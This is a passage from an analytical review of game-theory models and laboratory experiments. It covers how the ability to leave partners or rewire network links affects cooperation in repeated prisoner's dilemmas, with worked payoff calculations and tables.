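When the benefit is three times the cost, the limit is 0.25. With ρ = 1/6, the population settles at about 82% cooperators if it starts with more than about 18%, and otherwise defectors take over. Cooperators never take over completely, because a rare defector would find a new cooperator to exploit in almost every round. As defectors become more common, they meet one another more often, because most cooperators are in lasting partnerships and aren't looking for new partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) reports a similar result for learning programs under the same rule. Cooperation rises only if the population is varied enough, and it never becomes universal.

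In these populations, leaving works more through assortment than through deterrence. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both open with one round of defection and then cooperate. One responds to a later defection by leaving, the other by staying and defecting for good. In their example, cooperation has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and a fifth of pairs separate by chance each round. Cooperators earn an average of 1.6 per round with partners of their own type. A lone permanent defector earns about 1.3 among partners who leave, but only about 0.5 among partners who retaliate, because retaliators keep the defector in a partnership that yields nothing, while partners who leave free it to exploit someone else.

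The comparison can reverse when there are many defectors. If cooperators leave them, defectors find mainly other defectors looking for partners, and they earn less. Graser and colleagues prove that whenever a mixture of players who leave, players who retaliate and permanent defectors is heading towards cooperation, those who leave earn more than those who retaliate.

They also simulated populations of 100 in which mutation could produce almost any strategy. Averaged over a wide range of benefits and break-up probabilities, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave than when they could not, and it was not lower in any case. Leaving created assortment and also gave populations another way out of universal defection. The players never made errors, but under a strict rule of leaving, a single mistaken defection would end a good partnership.

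The 264 students in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues behaved differently from these simulated populations. They played in pairs, with a benefit three times the cost and a one-in-six chance that each pair would separate after a round. Cooperation averaged 72% when players could not leave, 56% when they could, and 32% when everyone changed partners every round. After a partner defected, players chose to stay 53% of the time, which helps explain why cooperation fell short of the 82% in the model. The simulations ran for many generations, long enough for retaliatory strategies to stop punishing defection and for defectors to take over. The students played only sixty rounds with the same people, too few for much of this to happen, which may be why retaliation worked better for them.

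### Many partners at once

Trust-building is hard to apply to a network under the single-action rule. A player with three established partners and one new one would have to defect on all four to put the new partner through the trust-building phase. In *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, a later working paper by the 2010 team, Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013) therefore rely on a different penalty for starting again, which is the time players need to build up a large set of partners.

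In the model, each player can propose a fixed number of links to strangers and can also accept links that strangers propose. Players cannot check a stranger's past, but they see what their partners do and cut every link to a defector after one round. The defector can immediately propose new links to replace the ones they had proposed. Links that others proposed take longer to replace, because established cooperators keep their partners and seldom look for new ones. A long-lived cooperator ends up with about as many accepted links as proposed ones, and so has about twice as many partners as a defector.

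If players live long enough and P = 0, universal cooperation is therefore stable when T is less than twice R. With T = 10 and R = 7, players must survive each round with a probability of at least 0.77, compared with 0.3 under permanent exclusion with one partner at a time. The game with R = 50 and T = 100 is exactly on the borderline, however long players live, because T is twice R.

When T is more than twice R, some defectors always remain. With T = 110, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −25, about 88% of very long-lived players cooperate. If S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, is low enough, cooperators must turn down some proposed links at random. They cannot tell who proposed a link, but random refusals hurt defectors more because defectors constantly need new partners. If S is lower still, no cooperation survives. Universal defection is an equilibrium at any payoffs.

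### How quickly neighbours must cut

Lucier and colleagues assume that cooperators cut every link to a defector after a single round, but experimenters often give players far fewer chances to do so. The calculation below, which is not taken from these papers, shows how often neighbours must be able to cut links to deter defection if losing existing links is the only penalty.

Suppose that all other players cooperate and cut links only to defectors. After a player defects, each neighbour cuts the link before the next round with probability q. A lost link earns nothing for the rest of the game, and neighbours who do not cut go on cooperating. Defecting once then gains T − R on each link. Another round follows with probability δ, and an intact link is then worth R/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is δqR/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays if

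q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δR).

The threshold is the same for permanent defection, because it earns T/(1 − δ(1 − q)) per link, while permanent cooperation earns R/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8, R = 50 and T = 100, as in the experiment by Rand and colleagues, q must be at least 0.25 for cooperation to earn at least as much as defection.

The actual chance in that experiment was only 0.05 or 0.15, depending on the update rate, because just one member of each drawn pair could decide.

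| Chance that a neighbour cuts, per round | Expected total per link from permanent defection | Expected total per link from permanent cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 417 | 250 |
| 0.15 | 313 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 250 |

Cutting links is not enough to deter defection at either rate. A single defection gains 50 points per neighbour, while the expected loss from cut links is 10 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. New links or retaliation would have to make up the remaining 40 points at the lower rate or 20 at the higher one. The result depends heavily on who may cut a link. If either member of a drawn pair could cut it, q would be 0.30 at the higher rate, which is enough for cutting alone to deter defection.

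Under these rules, new links do not close the gap if everyone else cooperates. At the higher rate, each cooperator not yet linked to a player is worth about 136 points to that player over the rest of the game, whether the player always cooperates or always defects. A cooperator forms such links more easily and keeps them, but a defector earns twice as much from each while it lasts. Defectors can also restore links that others have cut, which raises their expected total per existing link from 313 to 364 points. If new links required both players' consent, cooperators could refuse defectors, who would then lose both gains.

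Retaliation can close the gap more easily. A permanent defector earns P = 0 from a neighbour who starts defecting for good, the same as from a cut link. It would be enough for about 12% of the neighbours who had not cut the link to start doing this each round at the higher update rate, or about 21% at the lower one. Groups with many conditional cooperators could plausibly reach either figure. High cooperation at a q of 0.15 is therefore poor evidence that the fear of losing links is enough on its own. Players may also have expected their neighbours to defect in return, or cooperated for reasons other than their own earnings.

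## Experiments comparing fixed and changeable networks

To test whether being able to change partners raises cooperation, experimenters compare groups that can do so with groups whose links stay fixed. The size of the difference depends partly on how much the fixed groups cooperate, and most of them have cooperated little.

### Fixed networks

Theorists expected even a fixed network to help cooperators, who would form clusters and mostly benefit one another. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this idea in 2012. They put 625 people on a lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where some people had many more neighbours than others. Neither network sustained cooperation, and people cooperated no more on the uneven network than on the lattice.

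Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used a related game in which each of 24 players chose how much to contribute to a fund for their neighbours. They compared five networks, ranging from separate, fully linked cliques to a random network. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions, although conditional cooperators should do best in cliques, where they can encourage one another to contribute. Further experiments with artificial players showed that people did generally behave like conditional cooperators.

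Takács and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap between theory and experiment. The benefit of cooperating may have been too small relative to its cost, the first cooperators may have been too few or badly placed, or people may have learned from one another that defecting earns more.

### When a fixed network is enough

Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the first of these reasons in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). A rule from evolutionary game theory predicts that cooperation can last on a fixed network if the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than the number of neighbours per player (b/c > k).

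The rule is easiest to see on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. Suppose a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, and each cooperator gives up 10 points per neighbour.

| Player | Earnings if the benefit is 60 | Earnings if the benefit is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the row | 100 | 20 |
| Cooperator at the border | 40 | 0 |
| Defector at the border | 60 | 20 |
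| Defector inside the row | 0 | 0 |

Players now occasionally copy one of their two neighbours, more often the one who earned more. If the benefit is 60, the cooperator at the border sees a cooperator with 100 points and a defector with 60, while the defector at the border sees a cooperator with 40 and a defector with 0. Both are more likely to copy the cooperator, so cooperation tends to spread. If the benefit is 20, each of them sees two neighbours with equal earnings, and neither type has an advantage. The argument requires players to compare their neighbours with each other and ignore their own earnings, because the defector at the border earns more than the cooperator next door in both cases.

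In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when they kept the same neighbours and fell when the computer reshuffled everyone before each round. In the second, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online. Rand and colleagues combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours, and the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours in three of the nine combinations. Cooperation levelled off in those three, taken together, and continued to fall in the other six. Reshuffling again made cooperation fall, even when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

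The players' choices also fit the clustering that the theory predicts. When the rule held, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5% of the time, compared with 14% when it did not. Defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

For a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are not defined by a cost and a benefit, the equivalent of b/c is (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). Using this formula, the 2014 paper shows that players in most earlier fixed networks had too many neighbours for their payoffs.

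| Experiment on a fixed network | Ratio | Neighbours per player | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues (2011) | 2 | 3.25 on average | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | 5 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | No |
| Rand and colleagues (2014), where b/c > k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes |

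Cooperation failed in the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues even though it satisfied the rule. Rand and colleagues give two reasons to discount this result. The experiment tested only one group on each network, so it produced two independent outcomes, and its high-school students may have tried out more moves at random than older players would. The first reason has some merit, because the effects of an unlucky start can spread through a connected group. But luck should matter less among 600 people than among 20, and cooperation failed in both groups.

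It is also unclear why people would follow the rule. Its derivation assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more, but the comparison by Grujić and colleagues suggests that people do not. The 2014 paper offers another possible explanation, which is that people are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c > k, a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour still earns more than zero, so such people would keep cooperating. Simulated players who learn from experience also produced the pattern in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*. With two neighbours, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2.

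In the two best-known experiments on changeable networks, by Rand and colleagues in 2011 and by Wang and colleagues, the ratio was well below the number of neighbours. These experiments therefore measured what changeable links add where a fixed network was unlikely to sustain cooperation. Changeable links might add much less where a fixed network already sustains it.

### The 2011 experiment

Rand and colleagues recruited nearly 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played in groups of about 20, or roughly ten groups for each of the four conditions. At the start, the computer linked a random fifth of all pairs in each group.

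| Condition | What happened to the links after each round | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | The computer drew a new random network | Fell |
| Fixed | Nothing | Fell |
| Slow updating | Players could change the link in 10% of pairs | Fell |
| Fast updating | Players could change the link in 30% of pairs | Stayed high |

In the later rounds, players cooperated significantly more in the fast groups than in the fixed or slow ones. However, fewer groups played those rounds. With a continuation probability of 0.8, about 41% of games should reach a fifth round and about 13% a tenth.

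Players tended to cut links to defectors and form links to cooperators. At the start, most of their decisions were about new links. In a group of 20, 38 of the 190 pairs were linked at first, so if the computer drew 57 pairs in a fast group, about 46 would be unlinked and about 11 linked. Jordan and colleagues show that players in the fast groups formed many more links than they cut in the early rounds. By about round five, they were forming and cutting links at similar rates, and the most common decision was to leave a pair as it was.

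A cooperator pays for each neighbour, so every new link raises the cost of cooperating. On a fixed network, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours (b/c > k), which implies that extra neighbours make cooperation harder to sustain. In the fast groups, however, cooperation survived while the number of links grew. Cooperators were more likely than defectors to form and keep links with other cooperators, so they could expect more in return for the extra cost.

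Before each decision about a link, the player making it saw what the other player had done in the last round, even if the two were strangers. Afterwards, players also learned how many people had linked to them and how many had cut them off. Players on the fixed network saw only their neighbours' actions. The fast groups therefore differed from the fixed ones in both their freedom to change partners and what they could see, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Since most early decisions were about strangers, a player's last action probably affected who linked to them more than who cut them off. The slow groups also saw strangers' last actions, but for a third as many pairs, and their cooperation fell. Other experimenters dispute whether links must change quickly for cooperation to last.

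Random assignment makes it likely that the rules caused the difference in cooperation between conditions. They could have done so by giving players an incentive to cooperate, by sorting cooperators together or by showing players how strangers behaved, and random assignment alone does not distinguish between these explanations. *Study on Cooperation Finds Subjects Online* (Reston, 2011) reports that excluded defectors became twice as "eager to cooperate", but players within a group did not lose links at random, so these defectors may have differed from the others in other ways.

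Changing partners is not enough if players cannot choose them, as the reshuffled groups show, and moving through space does not seem to be enough either. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating the defectors next to them. Moving away from a defector may also mean leaving cooperative neighbours behind, whereas cutting a link gives up only that one partner.

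The stakes in online experiments are small. Participants in the online part of the 2014 work received $3 for taking part and earned an average of 93 cents more from the game. The paper cites two comparisons in which people played economic games much the same way online as in a laboratory, where the stakes were about ten times as high. These comparisons offer some reassurance about the small payments, but they provide little evidence about relationships on which people's income depends. The 2011 experiment also used a single set of payoffs, so it does not show how the effect varies with the temptation to defect.

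### How cooperation and defection spread

Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the fixed, slow and fast groups to see how players responded to their neighbours. Their model implies that, across the three conditions, a defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about 3.5 times as high when all neighbours had cooperated as when none had. Cooperators responded much more strongly to defection, and their odds of switching to it were about 15 times as high when all neighbours had defected as when none had.

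Jordan and colleagues expected both responses to be weaker in the fast groups, where players could cooperate to attract better partners. The defectors' response did start out weaker, and it grew over time. The table gives the chances their model implies for a defector with five neighbours in a fast group.

| What the five neighbours did last round | Chance of switching to cooperation in round 2 | Chance in round 6 |
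|---|---|---|
| All defected | 30% | 8% |
| All cooperated | 40% | 41% |

In round 2, when players were still forming many links, defectors often tried cooperating even if none of their neighbours had cooperated, but by round 6 they seldom did. Players who had just gained more new neighbours also paid less attention to what their neighbours had done, which fits the idea that people cooperate to attract partners. The number of links a player had just lost had no such effect.

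The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes cooperation as not contagious in changeable networks. Over all rounds, defectors in the fast groups were significantly more likely to switch to cooperating if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Before round five, the estimated response was slightly larger than the overall estimate for the fixed groups (1.02 compared with 0.81, on the model's scale), but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The data support a response that grew stronger over time in the fast groups, but they don't show that it was absent at the start.

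Defection spread in all three conditions and throughout the game, contrary to the prediction. Jordan and colleagues suggest that cooperators retaliated because they seldom had the chance to cut a link.

Such retaliation would make up for the rarity of cut links in the fast groups if about 12% of a defector's remaining neighbours started defecting for good each round. The model of Jordan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the actual response. In round 3, a cooperator's chance of defecting next rises from about 9% to 13% if one of five neighbours has defected, and from about 10% to 20% if one of three has. Both increases are smaller than 12 percentage points, and some of the players who retaliated presumably went back to cooperating. Retaliation and lost links together may therefore have been too weak to make cooperation more profitable than defection for a purely selfish player, although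 defection that spread further through the group would have added to the penalty.

### Selfish and prosocial players

If the threat of losing partners increases cooperation by appealing to self-interest, it should make selfish people cooperate more. Melamed and colleagues tested this by measuring people's preferences with a standard questionnaire an average of 26 days before they played. They classified 592 people as prosocial and 475 as egoists, then invited 360 of them to play in groups of 12. Some groups were all prosocial, some all egoists, and some half and half. Each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network and 12 on a changeable one, in random order, without knowing how long either game would last.

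Melamed and colleagues used the same payoffs as Wang and colleagues, but let players choose whether to cooperate with each neighbour separately. Everyone started with three links and could replace one partner after each round. Players knew nothing about a new partner's past, because Melamed and colleagues wanted to test changeable links without the information about strangers that earlier experimenters had provided.

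Among prosocial players, the changeable network multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7, both in all-prosocial groups and in mixed groups. Among egoists, the estimates were 1.9 in all-egoist groups and 1.8 in mixed groups, and neither differed significantly from no effect. Melamed and colleagues conclude that changeable networks promote cooperation only among prosocial people.

The results do not establish that only prosocial players are affected. The estimates for egoists are smaller but in the same direction, and the paper's main text does not report a test of whether the effects on the two types differ. With about ten groups of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on egoists. It is safer to conclude that the effect on prosocial players is well supported and the effect on egoists is uncertain. Researchers cannot assign people to be prosocial, so any difference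 between the types might also reflect something else associated with their questionnaire answers.

Melamed and colleagues argue that prosocial people need changeable links because they want to cooperate but do not trust others to do the same. On a fixed network, one defensive defection can start a long exchange of defections between two people who would both rather cooperate. Prosocial players were 75% less likely to fall into such cycles on the changeable network.

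Players dropped 41% of partners who defected and 15% of those who cooperated. In mixed groups, prosocial players gained about half a link on average and egoists lost about a third of one. Although all new partners were assigned at random, dropping defectors was enough to leave prosocial players with more partners of their own type.

This is evidence that changeable links can raise cooperation when players see only their own partners' behaviour. Fehl and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2011. However, a defector could not easily make up for lost partners, because dropped players got no replacement partners and two players who had separated could not meet again.

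### Links that nobody can cut

Some relationships outside the laboratory are hard to leave, so Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, added a third kind of network, in which players could cut only about half of the links. The 334 students played in 20 groups of 12 to 24. Each group played 12 rounds on each kind of network, taking the three kinds in random order. The cost and benefit of cooperating were again 50 and 100, and players could choose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour.

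After every third round, players could drop one partner and propose a link to someone else, who could refuse. In half of the groups, players choosing a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated so far. Players in the other groups did not see this information. The table gives average cooperation in the last three rounds.

| Network | Groups without a record of candidates | Groups with a record |
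|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70% | 73% |
| Half-changeable | 86% | 90% |
| Changeable | 92% | 98% |

Changeable links raised cooperation by 22 percentage points without the record and by 25 with it. The record seems to have added little. Groups that saw it on the changeable network cooperated 6 points more there than groups that didn't, but they also cooperated 3 points more on the fixed network, where nobody saw a record. The 3-point gap must come from chance or from habits formed in earlier games. However, cooperation on the changeable network was already at 92% without the record, so the record could raise it only a little further.

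On the half-changeable network, players cooperated 88.5% of the time over links they could cut and 81.1% over links they could not. Part of this gap probably arose because players could replace defectors only on the links they could cut. Players also cooperated significantly more over the uncuttable links on this network than over links on the fully fixed network. The choice of partners cannot explain this second difference, because both sets of links were assigned at random and players had to keep them.

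Harrell and colleagues found that cooperation rose after each opportunity to change partners, even towards neighbours whom players could not drop. The increase was just as clear in groups where candidates' records were hidden, so they suggest that cooperation spills over from links that players can drop to those they cannot, rather than that players are building a reputation with possible new partners. Players whom someone had just dropped also cooperated more with both kinds of neighbour, but only in the next round. People appear to respond to the possibility of losing partners by cooperating more in general, rather than by calculating separately for each link.

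Cooperation on the fixed network was also far higher than expected for a benefit of only twice the cost. In 2011, cooperation on the fixed network had decayed with the same cost and benefit. One likely reason for the difference is that the students could retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, which the single-action rule prevents. They also had more practice, and cooperation was higher in the second and third games than in the first. If the single-action rule lowers cooperation on fixed networks, experiments that impose it will tend to find a larger advantage for changeable networks.

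## Experiments on how often links can change and what a link pays

In the 2011 experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperation held when 30% of pairs could change their links after each round and fell when only 10% could. Cooperation may need a minimum rate between the two, or it may rise gradually with the rate. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a survey of ways to model opinion manipulation, describes cooperation as depending on players being able to cut links fast enough, but also cites a model in which it depends on an optimal rate. Experimenters who tested more rates disagree in a similar way about whether cooperation needs a fast enough rate or an optimal one.

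### From one change per game to several per round

Wang and colleagues put 24 people in each group and told them that the game would last 12 rounds. Each player began with five neighbours, either in one of four separate cliques or on a random network. Everyone could see the last five actions of everyone else in the group. After every r rounds, each player could make up to k changes by cutting a link or proposing a new one, which the other player could refuse.

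Changing links after the last round would have been pointless, so a player had k × (12/r − 1) changes in a whole game.

| When players could change links | Up to 1 change each time | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every round | 11 per game | 33 | 55 |
| After every third round | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| After the sixth round only | 1 | 3 | 5 |

When players could change links after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until near the end of the game, while it declined on the fixed networks. Average payoffs were several times as high as on the fixed networks. When players had only one opportunity to change links, after the sixth round, the effect was small. A single change made no significant difference, and three or five changes raised cooperation significantly in groups that started on a random network but not in those that started in cliques.

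Three changes spread over a game were therefore enough for a clear effect, and further changes added less and less. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no threshold. Their data more strongly support the narrower claim that players do not need to change links often. They ran about four games for each combination of rules, too few to distinguish a threshold between one and three changes per game from a steep rise that then flattens. Bara and colleagues object that the range of rates was too narrow to reveal a threshold, but it ran from one change per game to several per round, and to 23 per round in later games. Any threshold under these rules must therefore be very low.

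Cooperation in the first round was also higher when players could change links after every round or every third round. Nobody had cut or added a link yet, so assortment cannot explain the difference. Players seem to have cooperated because they expected their first action to affect who would link to them later, which is good evidence for the incentive route.

Another possible reason is that participants had learned in earlier games that people cooperate when links can change. Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, so the average participant played about 21 of them, and some played many more. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the treatments and allowed for individual differences and experience in their analysis. Experience is therefore unlikely to have favoured one treatment over another, but the results still come from a small group of practised players.

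### The last rounds

As the twelfth round approached, cooperation collapsed, ending as low as it did on the fixed networks. The incentive route predicts this when players know which round is the last. With payoffs T, R, P and S of 7, 4, 1 and −1, defecting on a cooperator gains 3 points at once. If the neighbour then cuts the link, the defector loses 4 points for every later round in which the neighbour would have cooperated. A player who defects in the last round avoids this loss because no rounds follow.

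The less likely neighbours are to cut a link after a defection, the earlier defection becomes worthwhile. Suppose each neighbour cuts at once with probability q, and otherwise keeps the link and cooperates for the n rounds that remain. Defecting once is then profitable if 3 is greater than 4qn. This holds only in the last round if every neighbour cuts, but whenever seven or fewer rounds remain if one in ten does. Players who expect others to defect in the last round have reason to start even sooner.

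The experiments that hide or randomise the end of the game avoid this collapse. Their average cooperation levels are therefore not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, which include several rounds in which players had little left to lose by defecting.

### What a cut is worth

Partner choice can deter defectors only if cooperators cut or refuse links with them. In the original game of Wang and colleagues, only 10% of link changes were cuts. A cooperator gained 4 points per round by adding a link to another cooperator, but only 1 by cutting a link to a defector, which raised the payoff from that link from −1 to 0. Because the number of changes was limited, it made sense to add cooperators first and tolerate the occasional defector. Two linked defectors each earned 1 point from their link, so neither had a reason to cut it.

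When players could change links after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors and rarely cut those links afterwards. Assortment came mainly from cooperators refusing proposals and defectors not making them. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector as to a cooperator, which was probably a mistake. If cooperators accept 40% of the time, proposing to one is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points per round on average, while proposing to a defector is worth at most 1. A rejected proposal used up one of the player's link changes, and defectors may have expected more rejections than they would have received.

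The choice between adding and cutting links does not explain everything. In groups with three or five changes per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. Players had hardly anyone left to add, so cutting a link no longer meant giving up a more useful change. Yet when a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators began to defect instead of cutting their links to them, and defection spread through the whole group.

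To test whether the payoffs were responsible, Wang and colleagues lowered S from −1 to −5 and P from 1 to −1, leaving T and R unchanged. Cutting a link to a defector now saved a cooperator 5 points, more than the 4 points gained by linking to another cooperator, and two linked defectors each lost 1 point. The table shows one round's earnings for a player linked to all 23 others, of whom 20 cooperate and 3 defect.

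| The player's choice | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and keep all links | 77 | 65 |
| Cooperate and cut the three defectors | 80 | 80 |
| Defect and keep all links | 143 | 137 |
| Defect and cut the three defectors | 140 | 140 |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator gains only 3 points by cutting links to the three defectors, and a player who is about to defect loses 3. Under the modified payoffs, the cooperator gains 15 points and the defector gains 3. Defecting still earns far more in a single round in both cases, and the temptation is larger in a dense network. A player with five cooperative neighbours gains 15 points by defecting, while the player in the table gains 66 under the original payoffs.

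The modified payoffs raised cuts to 22% of all link changes. Wang and colleagues ran nine games with changeable links, and in seven of them cooperation was above 90% in nine of the twelve rounds. Players again added links quickly at the start. This time they cut links as fast as they could when defection began to spread near the end, and the remaining cooperators separated themselves from the defectors.

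Cooperation rose even though the new payoffs made it riskier. Against a defector, defecting now earned 4 points more than cooperating, up from 2, so players who feared defection had a stronger reason to defect first. However, Wang and colleagues changed S and P together, so the experiment does not show which change mattered. Cooperation could have risen because cooperators had more reason to cut defectors, because defectors no longer profited from one another, or because a group in which everyone defected now lost points instead of gaining them. The evidence also comes from only three games at each of the three update rates, plus three on a fixed network.

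In general, a player who can make only a few changes prefers cutting a defector to adding a cooperator when −S is greater than R. If cooperating has a cost c and gives the partner a benefit b, this condition becomes b < 2c. In the 50-and-100 game, b = 2c, so either change is worth 50 points. But participants in the 2011 experiment never had to choose between the two changes, because each decision concerned a single pair that the computer had drawn.

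### Nine update rates

Some theorists had predicted that cooperation would suffer if links changed too fast. A cooperator who drops a defector at once cannot convert them by example, and frequent changes give defectors more chances to find new cooperators to exploit. Shirado, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) with 1,529 people in 90 groups. Each person took part only once.

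The 50-and-100 payoffs, the single-action rule and the rules for changing links were the same as in the 2011 experiment. One random member of each drawn pair decided alone whether to change the link between them. Groups averaged 17 people and played 15 rounds, without knowing the number in advance.

Shirado and colleagues varied the share of pairs that could change their link each round, running ten groups at each of nine rates: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. About 65% of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation visibly declined at 0, 30 and 100%, but stayed fairly steady at 70%, where the estimated trend was most favourable.

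With ten groups per rate, the exact peak is uncertain, and Shirado and colleagues emphasize the shape of the curve more than the 70% figure. The main text gives an estimated trend for each rate but does not directly test whether 100% was worse than 70%. This matters because without a real decline from 70% to 100%, the results would fit a gradual rise that levels off. Uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the decline, since about 10% of participants left early and that share did not differ significantly across rates.

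Both cooperators and defectors were more willing to link to defectors early on, when they had few partners, and became choosier once they had more. When 10% of pairs could change, this early phase lasted until about the ninth round, but at 90 or 100% it was over after the first. In every condition where links could change, the network eventually settled at between 60 and 70% of possible links. When 30% of pairs could change, new links between cooperators and defectors formed faster than players cut old ones, so cooperators became increasingly surrounded by defectors.

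This was dangerous because of how players responded to their neighbours. Shirado and colleagues used data from all the groups to estimate how likely people were to switch, and their formulas imply the following chances.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | A cooperator switches to defection | A defector switches to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 59% |

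These estimates can be used to calculate how much assortment would stop cooperation from declining. Suppose that 65% of players cooperate and that 65% of everyone's neighbours do too. About 24% of the cooperators then switch to defection and 37% of the defectors switch to cooperation. Since there are more cooperators, nearly 16% of the group switches to defection and only 13% switches to cooperation. If cooperators instead had 70% cooperative neighbours while defectors still had 65%, equal numbers would switch each way. A fairly small amount of assortment could therefore stop the decline, though this calculation treats all players as alike.

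### Can links change too fast?

Shirado and colleagues describe the failure of cooperation at very fast rates of link change as an arms race. Cooperators cut many links to defectors in the first rounds, but defectors kept reconnecting to them. Cooperators who could not drop all their defecting neighbours eventually defected in response. Some participants defected throughout, regardless of how many links they lost, and defection spread from them to conditional cooperators. Because players saw only the last action of the person they were considering, they could not tell a persistent defector from someone who had just retaliated.

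Players cut links between cooperators and defectors faster than they formed new ones only at rates of 70 to 90%. This matches the pattern of cooperation, but the rules do not give defectors an advantage at 100%. Suppose cooperators always cut links to defectors and defectors always link to cooperators. Whenever the computer draws such a pair, each player has a 50% chance of deciding. The pair therefore ends up linked half the time, whether the computer draws it every round or once in ten rounds.

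Faster updating shortens both the wait before a cooperator can cut a link to a defector and the wait before the defector can return. Each wait averages nearly seven rounds at an updating rate of 30% and two rounds at 100%. A defector who is linked to each cooperator half the time earns 0.5 × 100 = 50 points per cooperator per round, the same as a cooperator earns from another cooperator who stays linked. In this game, fast updating can remove a defector's advantage over a cooperator, but even the fastest updating cannot put the defector at a disadvantage as long as the others keep cooperating.

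This calculation predicts that the benefit of more frequent link changes levels off. It does not predict that cooperation falls again, so any fall must come from how people behave. One likely cause is the rush of new links after the first round when links could change most often. By then, players had seen only one action from each person and were still accepting almost any partner. Cooperators then had many defecting neighbours at once, and many of them may have started to defect before they could repair their networks.

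### Paying for a new partner

All of these experimenters controlled how often players could change links. In 2014, Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann instead let players leave any partner after every round and varied the price of finding a new one. They recruited 400 students in Germany, who played 30 rounds in groups of ten without knowing how long the game would last. Each player started with three partners, the maximum, and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. Two cooperators earned 25 cents each, and two defectors earned nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 40 cents, and the cooperator lost 10.

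Links stayed fixed in ten groups. In the other thirty, players who had lost or left a partner could get a random new one, if another player also had room for one. A new link was free in ten of these groups, cost 10 cents in ten, and cost 50 cents in the rest.

Players cut fewer links at higher prices. At 50 cents, they cut 2.5% of links per round, or about one link every three rounds across the whole group. Yet cooperation was about 20% higher than on the fixed network, and it did not differ significantly among the three prices. At every price, most of the links players cut were to defectors. At 50 cents, they cut one of the 4,706 links between players who had both cooperated.

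Bednarik and colleagues conclude that the option to leave is enough by itself for high cooperation. Their experiment does show that links can matter a great deal even when they change little, so a low number of cuts is poor evidence that partner choice has no effect. But it does not show that cooperation would stay high if players rarely had the chance to leave, because players at every price could leave after every round. In the slow groups of 2011, players usually had to wait many rounds for a chance to cut a particular defector.

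Besides discouraging players from leaving their partners, a high price for new links removed the incentive to exploit one partner after another. A player who found a new cooperative partner every round, defected and moved on would earn 40 cents per round from that link if new partners were free and 30 cents if they cost 10, but would lose 10 cents if they cost 50. Steady cooperation earns 25 cents per round, so only the highest price makes this strategy less profitable than cooperating. Like the trust-building phase in the theory of voluntarily separable games, the price reduces what a player earns by starting again with someone new. Participants were more cooperative towards new partners when links cost 50 cents than when they were free.

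Players also adjusted how they treated defectors they kept. After a partner defected and the link survived, players defected against that partner 65% of the time when new links were free and 75% of the time when they cost 10 cents. At 50 cents the rate was 72%, not significantly different from the rate with free links. Charging for new links might do more harm under the single-action rule, where players cannot retaliate against one partner alone.

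### Threshold, steady rise or a best rate in the middle?

The experiments that varied how often links could change differ in how quickly a cooperator could drop a particular defector and in whether that defector could restore the link without the cooperator's consent.

| Experiment | Chance that a cooperator can cut a given defector | New links need consent | Effect of faster updating |
|---|---|---|---|
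| Rand and colleagues (2011) | 5% or 15% per round | No | Cooperation fell at the slower rate and held at the faster one |
| Shirado and colleagues | 0% to 50% per round | No | Cooperation was most stable at 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | Certain at each opportunity, within the limit on changes | Yes | Cooperation rose, with diminishing returns |
| Gallo and colleagues | 9% or 50% per round | Yes | Cooperation rose only weakly |

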